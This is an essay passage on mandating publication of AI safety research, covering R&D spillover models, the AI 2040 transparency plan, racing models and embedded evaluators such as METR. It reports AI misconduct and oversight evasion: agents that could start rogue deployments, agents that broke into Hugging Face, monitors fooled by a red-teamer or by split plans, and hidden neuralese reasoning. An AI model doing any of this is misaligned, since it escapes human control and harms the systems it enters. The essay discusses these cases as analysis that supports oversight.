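Economists have studied this trade-off in work on research spillovers, which are the benefits other firms get from one firm's research without paying for it. In the game above, a company either does a study or drops it, but real companies can also do somewhat less research. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) models two firms that choose how much research to do before they compete to sell the same product.

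Each firm's research lowers its own unit cost by x and its rival's by βx. At β = 0 a firm's research does nothing for its rival, and at β = 1 it helps the rival as much as it helps the firm itself. The product's price falls as the two firms sell more, according to a − bQ, where Q is their total output. A firm's unit cost before any research is A, and research costs γx²/2, so each further cost reduction is more expensive than the last. If the firms set their research budgets separately, each chooses

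x = (a − A)(2 − β) / (4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)).

If they set their budgets jointly to maximise their combined profit, but still compete for customers, each chooses

x = (a − A)(1 + β) / (4.5bγ − (1 + β)²).

The table gives results for a − A = 160 and bγ = 4. Usable research is a firm's own research plus the part of its rival's research that reaches it.

| Share of research that reaches the rival | Separate budgets: research per firm | Separate budgets: usable research per firm | Joint budgets: research per firm | Joint budgets: usable research per firm |
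|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Half | 15.2 | 22.9 | 15.2 | 22.9 |
| All | 10 | 20 | 22.9 | 45.7 |

With separate budgets, the firms do less research as more of it reaches their rivals, which is the effect that critics of a mandate fear. But each firm can also use more of the other's work. When everything spills over, each firm does exactly half as much research as it would under complete secrecy but has the same amount to use, whatever the values of the other quantities in the formula. A firm has the most usable research when half of its rival's work reaches it, so partial disclosure might do better than either extreme. However, it is unknown what value of β would correspond to publishing results, methods or code.

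The paper's best-known result, shown in the right-hand columns, is that when β is above 0.5, firms that set their research budgets jointly do more research than firms that set them separately. A firm deciding alone ignores the help its research gives a rival or counts it as a loss, while firms deciding together count the benefit to both. When little spills over, firms that set budgets jointly do less research, because each firm's research mainly takes business from the other. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) later corrected their ranking for small spillovers. When β is 0.4 or lower, firms that compete in both research and sales come closer to the socially best amount of research than firms that cooperate in either.

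A publication mandate would raise β but leave the budgets separate. The industry would therefore move down the columns for separate budgets, without the large gains shown in the joint columns. The size of the change would also vary with the type of research. In their correction, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin expect general research to spill over more than applied work, because a firm has more difficulty keeping the benefits of general research to itself. A mandate would then change little for a broad idea like Constitutional AI, but more for a monitor built around one company's product, where secrecy protects more of the return.

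These results don't apply directly to AI, because the two firms in the model are identical, their research lowers production costs, and neither benefits from a safer industry. Adding a shared benefit like s would give each firm more reason to do research and to want the other to have it. The authors described their analysis as "very partial".

The model is a reason to pair a mandate with some common funding for safety research, so that no company could save money by waiting for the others. Askell and colleagues recommended joint work on safety problems, shared datasets and common benchmarks, within the limits of antitrust law. They found that such active collaboration was still fairly limited in 2019, partly because companies struggled to separate research from their product plans. Joint funding could hurt customers if the cooperation spread from research to sales. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's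 model, firms that coordinate both do even more research than firms that coordinate research alone, but they produce less and customers pay more.

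## The case for publishing nearly everything

Critics of a mandate and supporters of a uniform rule both see a developer's lost lead as a drawback. Others agree that publication would erode the lead but consider this a benefit. They argue that developers take risks with safety because they are racing for leads, so a rule that made leads hard to keep would give them less reason to race.

The fullest version of this position is in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario from the nonprofit AI Futures Project. Its authors, who include former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, call it a recommendation and not a prediction. It proposes that the United States and China agree to slow AI development so that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Under the agreement, developers would have to accept total research transparency, which would make nearly all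 frontier research public at once. Kokotajlo told Axios, in *First look*, that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers a model learns in training. Anybody with a copy of the weights can run the model.

### What would be public and what would stay closed

The plan separates data centres that only run approved models for customers from those where companies train models and do experiments. Technology companies would still own the research centres, but American and Chinese monitors would make sure the companies logged their work there. Anybody could ask to see the code, the documentation, the prompts and the models' chains of thought. Weights, some of the training data and some training settings would go into a closed database that no human, not even the developer's staff, could look at directly.

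Members of the public could also buy computing time in the research centres and run experiments on a half-trained model with the same access as the company's researchers.

To stop weights from leaking through these requests, the plan caps outgoing data at about one megabyte per second, auctions that capacity and publishes a copy of whatever leaves. At that speed, a few megabytes of training code would get out within seconds. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take 23 days even if nobody else were using the connection. So the cap gives weights some protection and algorithms almost none, as the project intends.

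Even a rule to publish everything would leave some disputes about what counts as research. One commenter on the plan pointed out that this is hard to define when companies are trying to get around the rule, and a company could present a valuable method as part of a closed dataset.

### Why a company might drop a risky method

A model that reasoned in its own internal code, which researchers call neuralese, might be more capable than one with a readable chain of thought, but it would be harder to monitor. Although many researchers would regret the switch, each company has a reason to work on neuralese because a rival might develop it first.

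Total research transparency would weaken this motive in two ways. A company would see at once if a rival made a serious attempt to develop neuralese, so it would not need to start its own project as a precaution. And if it did develop neuralese, its model would be harder to monitor, while its rivals would immediately share the advantage.

Suppose the method costs 6 to develop and earns a company 2 for every month that no rival has it. With a lead of nine months, the company makes 18 − 6 = 12. If rivals copy the method after one month, the company loses 4. The project loses money if the lead is under three months.

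Confidential government audits would not have this effect, because the company would keep its lead over other developers. The company would also have a reason to persuade the auditors that neuralese was less dangerous than it sounded.

The argument assumes that rivals can use what they read almost immediately. In an online discussion opened by the AI Futures Project, one participant objected that the plan neglects first-mover advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives two reasons to take this seriously in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). Copying an idea takes time and effort, so its originator may have a short monopoly even if it publishes everything. In the example above, the company would still make 2 if rivals needed four months to start using the published method. The originator may also own something that the idea makes more valuable. For example, a mining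 company with difficult ore deposits gains from a new extraction technique even if its competitors are free to copy it.

To slow research, the project's plan has governments limit algorithmic progress directly, with transparency as a second layer of defence. Another participant in the discussion says that Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, conceded on a podcast that regulation would have to do most of the slowing. Dean was responding to the suggestion that publication might speed research up, because scientists like credit for their discoveries and could now get it at well-funded companies.

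One of the authors replied in the same discussion that where publication does discourage research on algorithms, this is "a feature, not a bug". They would rather have AI improve through more computing power, which governments can more easily observe and reverse. But many safety methods are algorithms too. A developer that would lose its return on a better monitor might stop building one, just as it might under a narrower mandate. The project expects outsiders to make up for this, because far more safety researchers would have access to the latest models. That is plausible for work that needs ideas and a modest budget, but less so for work that needs a large share of a data centre. The project also concedes that companies might avoid studies that would make them look bad, because they could no longer hide the results.

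### How much would leak under each regime

The project compared total research transparency with two more secretive regimes that would also let governments verify an agreement. It estimated what share of algorithmic progress would leak under each.

| Regime | What leaves the research centre | Estimated share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everything except weights, some data and a little other sensitive information | About 67% |
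| Filtered transparency | Auditors' redacted reports, weights sent to other secure centres, and the researchers themselves when they go home | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Only weights sent to other secure centres; researchers and auditors live on site and cannot communicate with anybody outside | About 14% |

These figures are guesses. The project calls them very rough, says its members are not security experts, and invites experts to make their own forecasts.

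Even so, if the middle figure is about right, roughly 70% of what would get out under full publication would get out anyway, despite guards, redactions and auditors, mainly because researchers can remember an algorithm and repeat it outside. Preventing most of these leaks would mean confining the researchers too. But about a third of progress would stay private even under total transparency. The project expects large improvements in datasets to be harder to copy than a new model design.

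The estimates leave out timing, which matters a great deal to a competitor. A developer whose method leaks after two years may already have earned most of what it could from the method, but might have earned nothing if it had published on the first day. None of the regimes describes a present-day company, so the estimates also don't show how much leakage would increase from its current level.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that covert projects would benefit from whatever leaks, and that nobody could take back a dangerous algorithm once it was public. But it argues that a secret project would have too little computing power to make much use of one. In its scenario, such a project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, which is 1/400 of the world's total of about 200 million at the start of 2029.

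This answer works as long as powerful AI needs enormous computing power. Some commenters expect researchers to find a far more efficient way of learning, which could make modest hardware enough for dangerous AI, and one worried that new techniques could upgrade models whose weights are already public. The project would try to get governments to ban such research before it succeeded. If governments acted too slowly, immediate publication would give one company's dangerous discovery to everyone.

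### What an outside evaluator gains from openness

Ajeya Cotra gave a different argument for total research transparency in an essay on Planned Obsolescence, and it would hold even if publication did nothing to slow the race. She works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and had just spent months helping to produce its report on the risk of companies losing control of their models.

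METR had to justify each question to the companies in advance by showing an obvious link to that risk. Its staff could ask about dangers they already had in mind, such as whether any models reasoned in neuralese. All four participating companies said theirs did not. But the staff could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail, although the answer might have pointed to a danger they had not thought of. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without its blueprints, by asking the owner whether he knew of any unlocked doors.

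The companies' lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what they had shared. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss all the evidence. When the group could finally talk to more peers, those peers raised many considerations it had missed. Cotra argues that if the research had been public, that conversation could have started on the first day. Outsiders could also have checked for themselves whether companies were following good practice. She thinks researchers at rival companies would be especially good at this because they have the most relevant expertise and the best incentives to speak up.

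This testimony is credible, partly because it reflects poorly on the kind of outside review that METR itself carries out. Even *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review of the plan, agrees that people outside the companies need to know how AI models are trained. But much of the problem Cotra describes comes from narrow questions and strict confidentiality. Companies could answer broader questions and let more people see the answers without publishing their algorithms. Only the help from rivals' researchers clearly requires competitors to see one another's work.

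Cotra concedes that the plan would force the world's most powerful companies to all but wipe out their "ludicrously valuable IP". The United States would also give up much of its lead over China. She expects governments to settle for something more limited, built on outside auditing. The AI Futures Project expects leading companies and much of the US executive branch to dislike the plan. Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, counts China's access to the algorithms among the concessions most likely to prevent a deal. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right policy to people who would probably not listen, which is a fair defence of publishing a proposal but doesn't make it any more likely to become law.

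### Sharing the model and keeping the research private

A narrower proposal, called internal model transparency, appeared in September 2026. A company would have to let researchers at rival companies use its models as soon as it started using them internally, but it could keep its algorithms, code and data private.

The proposal is aimed at the race to automate AI research. Suppose Anthropic has the best coding model and Google DeepMind has the best data for training a scientific model. At present, Anthropic can use its coding model to build a better scientific model than DeepMind's. If DeepMind could use the same coding model along with its own data, it could build the better scientific model. Anthropic would have paid for a research tool that helped its competitor at least as much. Each company would have a reason to spend less on automating research and wait for somebody else to do it.

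Companies seem to value this advantage. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models because OpenAI's staff were using Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, shortly before OpenAI launched GPT-5.

The rule would also let rivals' safety staff test models that the public never sees. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that included an unreleased research model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Safety teams at Anthropic or DeepMind might have noticed a problem earlier if they could have tested that model.

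A regulator would have much less to inspect than under total research transparency, and one country could adopt the rule alone. The regulator would still have to stop companies from giving rivals a weakened model or charging an absurd price. Rivals might also use their access to distill the model, and the developer would then lose more than its research tool. Good coding models earn a great deal from customers, so companies would keep building them even if they lost their research advantage.

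The proposal's most serious drawback is that it would probably speed up AI progress at first by bringing lagging companies back into the race. A slowdown is easier to arrange among a few companies than among many. Total research transparency has the same problem on a larger scale, because it would also give the laggards the methods. The AI Futures Project wants them to catch up because it fears that one company or government could otherwise control the best AI. It expects regulation to keep the larger group of companies from racing.

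### When openness makes a race more dangerous

A leading developer may feel unable to be cautious if its rivals are close behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

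A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The paper calls e enmity, a measure of how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's skill and the leader is ahead of the second team by D. To overtake, the second team must be less safe than the leader by D, so its AI would work with probability s − D. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It has no reason to overtake when these are equal:

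s − D = s(1 − e), which gives s = D/e.

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of D/e, up to a maximum of 1. If e = 1 and publication cuts the lead D from 0.8 to 0.2, the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 80%. This is the strongest theoretical reason to worry about shrinking leads.

A possible reply, using the same formula, is that coming second may matter less if research is shared. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing technologies and discoveries could reduce enmity (e). If e fell from 1 to 0.2 along with the lead, the leader could be completely safe. Publication reduces the danger only if it reduces the stakes of losing proportionally more than it reduces the lead.

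The paper also compares outcomes when teams know more or less about each other's skill. The table applies the paper's formulas to four cases. The weight of skill is the top of the range from which each team's skill is drawn at random, so when it is low, a team can gain a lot by taking risks.

| Teams | Enmity | Weight of skill | Risk if nobody knows any team's skill | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if all teams know everyone's |
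|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The risk is always lowest when teams don't know anyone's skill, including their own. Weak teams that know they are weak cut corners, and so does a leader that can see a rival close behind. Going from two teams to five makes the race much more dangerous in these examples, which supports the worry about lagging companies. In the last row, where enmity is fairly low and taking risks helps a team win, the teams are safer if they all know everyone's skill than if each knows only its own.

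Information in this model means knowing how far along the other teams are. The results therefore apply more to publishing capability scores and progress than to publishing safety techniques. The model leaves out the possibility that a safety technique could let every team be safer without slowing down.

Bostrom makes a similar distinction in his 2017 paper, which he describes as a preliminary analysis. He considers openness about safety measures and a developer's goals plausibly good, but openness about source code, science and perhaps capabilities could intensify the race if it helps competitors catch up around the time that advanced AI arrives. The danger is greatest if safety precautions slow development or reduce performance, because a developer in a close race might then be able to win only by skipping them.

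Bostrom's distinction favours publishing safety research while keeping capability research private, which is close to how Carlini described Anthropic's policy. The AI Futures Project's argument about incentives favours publishing capability research too, because a mandate limited to safety research would leave most of each company's capability lead intact and so do little to discourage companies from racing for one. Safety methods that also make models more capable count as both kinds of research under Bostrom's distinction.

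The two views are easier to reconcile if governments also limit what companies may build. In the racing model, each team chooses its own level of safety, whereas under Plan A governments would ban practices they agreed were too dangerous. Companies with similar capabilities would then have less freedom to compete by cutting precautions. If a country made companies publish their capability research without such limits, it would narrow the gap between them and leave each free to cut precautions.

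## The case for disclosure to a restricted audience

A developer could limit who sees its research by sharing the details of a finding in confidence with an evaluator, a regulator or even a rival, and telling the public only the conclusion. Supporters argue that this would bring most of the safety benefit of publication, because a few well-informed people can spot a dangerous model or a weak safeguard without the developer revealing its method to all its competitors.

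In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic defends its policy of giving outside evaluators deep access and asking them to share their evidence and conclusions about the risks. It says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

The earlier game with two developers shows why a company might prefer restricted disclosure. Suppose that showing a finding to an evaluator gives each developer a safety benefit of 1, instead of the 2 from publishing it. Suppose also that the developer disclosing it loses 0.5 through staff time and occasional leaks, instead of 5 in lost business. A developer then gains 0.5 by disclosing, whatever its rival does. If both disclose, each gets 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5.

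| | Both publish | Both disclose only to an evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Each of two identical developers | 3 | 1.5 |
| Leader in safety research | −3 | 1.5 |
| Follower | 11 | 1.5 |

Identical developers would still do better if both published, but the leader would much prefer to disclose only to an evaluator. These results depend on how much of the safety benefit remains when only an evaluator sees the work. If less than a quarter remains, a developer would lose by disclosing alone and would again do so only if a law required it.

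### What METR learned inside four companies

METR tried this arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast its AI was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. In the public report that followed, METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to stop.

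Some of the evidence was material that a company would be reluctant to publish. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it included information about the models' architecture and incidents that companies had reported privately. The architecture showed that none of the companies' best models could reason at length without its chain of thought. The public could therefore learn that monitoring the chain of thought was likely to work, while rivals learned little about how any company had designed its models.

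One METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic playing an AI model trying to evade its monitors. The researcher disabled or fooled them with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, which stood in for a model's reasoning. The public learned about a real weakness from this exercise, while competitors got little help with building their own monitors.

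An evaluator can also make redactions less worrying. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assessed part of an Anthropic risk report. For this review, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, saw a draft of the company's internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Readers of the public version therefore knew that somebody outside Anthropic had read the missing passages.

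The four companies kept a good deal of control over the Frontier Risk Report, although they had no right to approve the whole text. Any of them could withdraw before approving the use of its non-public information, and the public would not have known that it had taken part. A company could have done this because it disliked its private report.

METR also let the companies redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. It told readers about a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR says in its summary that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to those conclusions. But it acknowledges that this judgement was subjective and that the redactions removed some interesting supporting details. METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly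 defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

METR says it made these choices partly to keep good relations with the companies. Its frankness about this makes the report easier to trust, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgment of what mattered. Avoiding comparisons probably made companies more willing to take part, since none risked looking worse than a competitor. It also prevented customers and regulators from using the report to favour the most careful company.

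### Showing the work to a rival

Other developers are better able than an evaluator to use a safety finding, because they have their own models to apply it to, but they are also the audience a company least wants to inform.

In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to run their in-house tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exchange. The tests covered flattery, reporting of wrongdoing, self-preservation and willingness to help people cause harm, as well as the ability to undermine safety tests and human oversight. Anthropic found that, with some external safeguards turned off, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were overall as well aligned as its own models, or better.

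Both companies released their findings at the same time, so neither had to face bad publicity alone. They tested finished models, which did not require them to share training methods. OpenAI later mentioned piloting tests across companies as part of its work on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. It said solving the problem "will go beyond any single lab".

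But the exchange covered only models that were already public. An outside researcher with an ordinary account could have run many similar tests, though with the safeguards on. The exchange is therefore little evidence that rivals would show each other unreleased models or unpublished research, which a mandate might force them to make public.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a more permanent arrangement. In March 2025 it announced that all its members, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of frontier AI. A company that discovered a new jailbreak could use the arrangement to warn the others before attackers learned of it. But because the exchanges are confidential, outsiders can't easily tell how much the companies share or whether anybody acts on it.

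Antitrust law may discourage companies from going further. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal, and judge most others by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may have tested only public models because they feared attention from regulators.

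The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research some protection. Courts must weigh the benefits of a qualifying collaboration, and anyone who sues successfully can recover only actual damages instead of three times that amount. Felstead thinks a well-drafted safety project could qualify, but the act excludes agreements that restrict output, such as an agreement to pause development. So sharing test methods or reports of failures looks much safer legally than agreeing on how to respond to them.

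Even so, companies have little official guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Felstead proposes new guidelines that would protect safety research, or an exemption like the one Congress created in 2015 for sharing information about cyber threats. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance, though this is more work for them.

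These reforms would remove some of the legal uncertainty, but there are good reasons to monitor such exchanges. If the largest developers shared their safety methods only with one another, smaller companies would have to reinvent them. Members could also use details about one another's unreleased models to judge when they needed to hurry and when they could relax. Publication would avoid shutting out smaller companies, but it would give the same details to every competitor.

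### The dispute over embedded evaluators

By autumn 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, an arrangement known as embedded evaluation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

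In October Reuters reported that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies feared for their trade secrets and were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Reuters also saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

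Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them until they had established a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI had also asked for time to fix problems before evaluators published them.

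Both companies also worried that evaluators might carry secrets to a competitor. One proposed safeguard would have company staff watch the evaluators as they worked. Another would bar anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. These measures would reduce leaks, but they would also make safety problems harder to find. An employee might be reluctant to tell an evaluator about a problem while a colleague is watching. The ban would make it harder for a small group of experts to notice that two companies had the same weakness. The ability to notice shared weaknesses was an advantage of METR's work with four companies at once.

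In September, the evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. The signatories ask for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that they also want embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's first choice, the consulting firm Accenture, would struggle to meet that condition because the two companies already run a joint business group.

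Retaliation became a concern in October, when OpenAI dismissed three employees. The company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, employees who saw the dismissals might hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions.

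### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as organisations that would work inside the company.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an arrangement between publication and secrecy. Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI must approve those staff, decides on any request for more access, and may ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may say publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions. It has editorial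 control apart from the redactions, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six people will spend four months checking whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their developers' control. Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

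This is less than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but the evaluators' own announcements support much of the article's criticism.

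In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a safety researcher complained that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators could ask to speak to employees it had not approved in advance.

The right to describe what OpenAI withheld benefits the public. Under the rules of METR's spring report, a company could leave silently and readers might never hear of a redaction. Under the November terms, readers can at least learn that Apollo couldn't confirm something or that OpenAI refused Transluce's request. The ban on results about internal models is harder to defend. A company may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it, and the public would hear nothing from Transluce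 about the risks during that time.

### A ladder of disclosure

These arrangements came out of private negotiations, and each evaluator got different terms. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes general rules for deciding who should see what. It compares them with the rules for drug companies, which publish trial protocols and data on side effects but keep their manufacturing methods secret. The proposal has four levels, L0 to L3.

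Suppose a company finds that its monitor catches 92% of attempts to cheat when a model works alone, but only 55% when several copies split the plan between them. The company has the test code, the monitor's design, and a set of prompts that reliably defeats the monitor. The levels would work roughly as follows.

| Level | What the company releases | What a rival gains |
|---|---|---|
| L0: public | The results, test code, prompts and design | It can repeat the test and copy the monitor |
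| L1: public with redactions | The results and most of the test code, with a reason for leaving out the prompts and design | It learns of the weakness and can look for it in its own monitor |
| L2: controlled access | The prompts and design, but only to approved outside researchers who repeat the test | Nothing, unless somebody leaks them |
| L3: delayed release | A public notice that the finding exists and why the company is holding it back, with the rest to follow once it has fixed the monitor | Little at first, and everything later |

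The company could combine these levels. It could publish the two percentages straight away, since any developer that runs several agents together may have the same problem. It could share the prompts only with outside researchers until it had a fix, because the prompts would help an attacker. It could restrict the design to those researchers for longer, because a rival could copy it. Other companies would then get the warning, which is probably the most useful part for safety, and the publisher would lose little beyond some embarrassment.

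The public would have to trust whoever decided what to withhold. Navaie would give that decision to a committee made up of the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no part in the study and an outside expert. For research inside a company, its own safety team could sometimes take the expert's place, though claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk would still need a named outside reviewer. The committee would record who could misuse the material, how much harm they could do, whether redaction or controlled access would be enough, which level applied and when to reconsider. A public log would list the members and the kinds of material withheld. Anybody could challenge a decision, and a new committee would review it.

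That procedure is better suited to dangerous prompts than to trade secrets. The ladder is also supposed to protect commercial confidentiality, but the committee's questions are about misuse and harm. None of them covers how much a company would lose if a rival copied its monitor, or how large that loss must be to justify keeping the design from the public. A company could answer them all honestly and still have no rule for the cases that matter most to its competitive position.

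### When evidence of danger is also a trade secret

The same gap causes trouble for evaluators. A person familiar with past dealings with the companies told Reuters that information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what a company considers crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions. For example, a new training method might make a model both more capable and more likely to deceive people. An evaluator could report the deception but might not be allowed to explain what caused it. Other developers could then adopt the same method without recognising the danger.

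Evaluators also have to stay on good terms with the companies. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated inside OpenAI. They planned to stay two days but spent six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. According to Reuters, they changed their report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from redacted non-public information, the changes removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they also said that the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report.

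This influence can exist even when everyone acts in good faith. An evaluator that offends a company may lose the chance to find the next problem, so it can reasonably believe that a milder report is better for safety. A legal right of access would ease that trade-off, but outsiders would still lack the evidence and could not notice what the evaluator had missed, which was Ajeya Cotra's main complaint about METR's work.

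Publication doesn't guarantee careful checking either. In a pilot study of ten published papers on alignment, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. The sample is tiny, he coded it alone, and a paper can't cite checks made after it appears. Still, the result suggests many published safety findings go unchecked for some time. An evaluator with six weeks, a company's cooperation and a duty to report may examine a finding more closely than the thousands of people who could read it if it were published.

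Evaluators are therefore a good substitute for publication when the aim is to find out whether one company's model or safeguard is dangerous, but a poor one when the aim is to spread a method. If a company's monitor is much better than everybody else's, an evaluator can confirm this and tell the public, but the other developers will still have worse monitors. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about development. A published finding can at least reach people who had no part in those decisions, including a rival's safety team that might act on it.

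## Which safety findings a competitor could exploit

A rival could use a published safety finding to make its own model less dangerous and to make it sell better. Only the gain in sales puts the developer that published the finding at a commercial disadvantage. That gain varies greatly with the type of finding. It also depends on how soon the rival could use the finding and whether the developer can release what outsiders need for safety while withholding the rest.

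Helen Toner heads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board. Her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) sorts AI companies' trade secrets into the models, the algorithms and know-how for training them, the training data and the chips. She finds little overlap between those secrets and the information the public most needs, such as test results, the goals developers train their models to pursue, and their reasons for thinking their precautions are good enough.

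Her list supports a mandate to publish results, but it doesn't include training methods, code or data, where safety research is most likely to overlap with trade secrets. Bommasani and colleagues also want companies to be more open about how they acquire training data, which Toner counts among those trade secrets.

### Learning from human ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with a model that can already write. The model produces two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. After thousands of these choices, the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score r that predicts what people will choose. The usual formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

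P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the reward model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. A three-point gap raises this to 95%. The developer then trains the first model by trial and error to write answers that score highly. A penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from its original writing, because it could otherwise learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

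Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI in 2017, worked on the method because he expected that most plausible ways of making AI safe would depend on people judging what a model does. He wanted a basic version working before taking on harder problems, such as judging work that people can't easily check. He and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in 2017, after using it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

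OpenAI later applied the method to language models, publishing its InstructGPT paper in 2022 and releasing ChatGPT later that year. In the paper, people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so the result was useful commercially as well as for safety.

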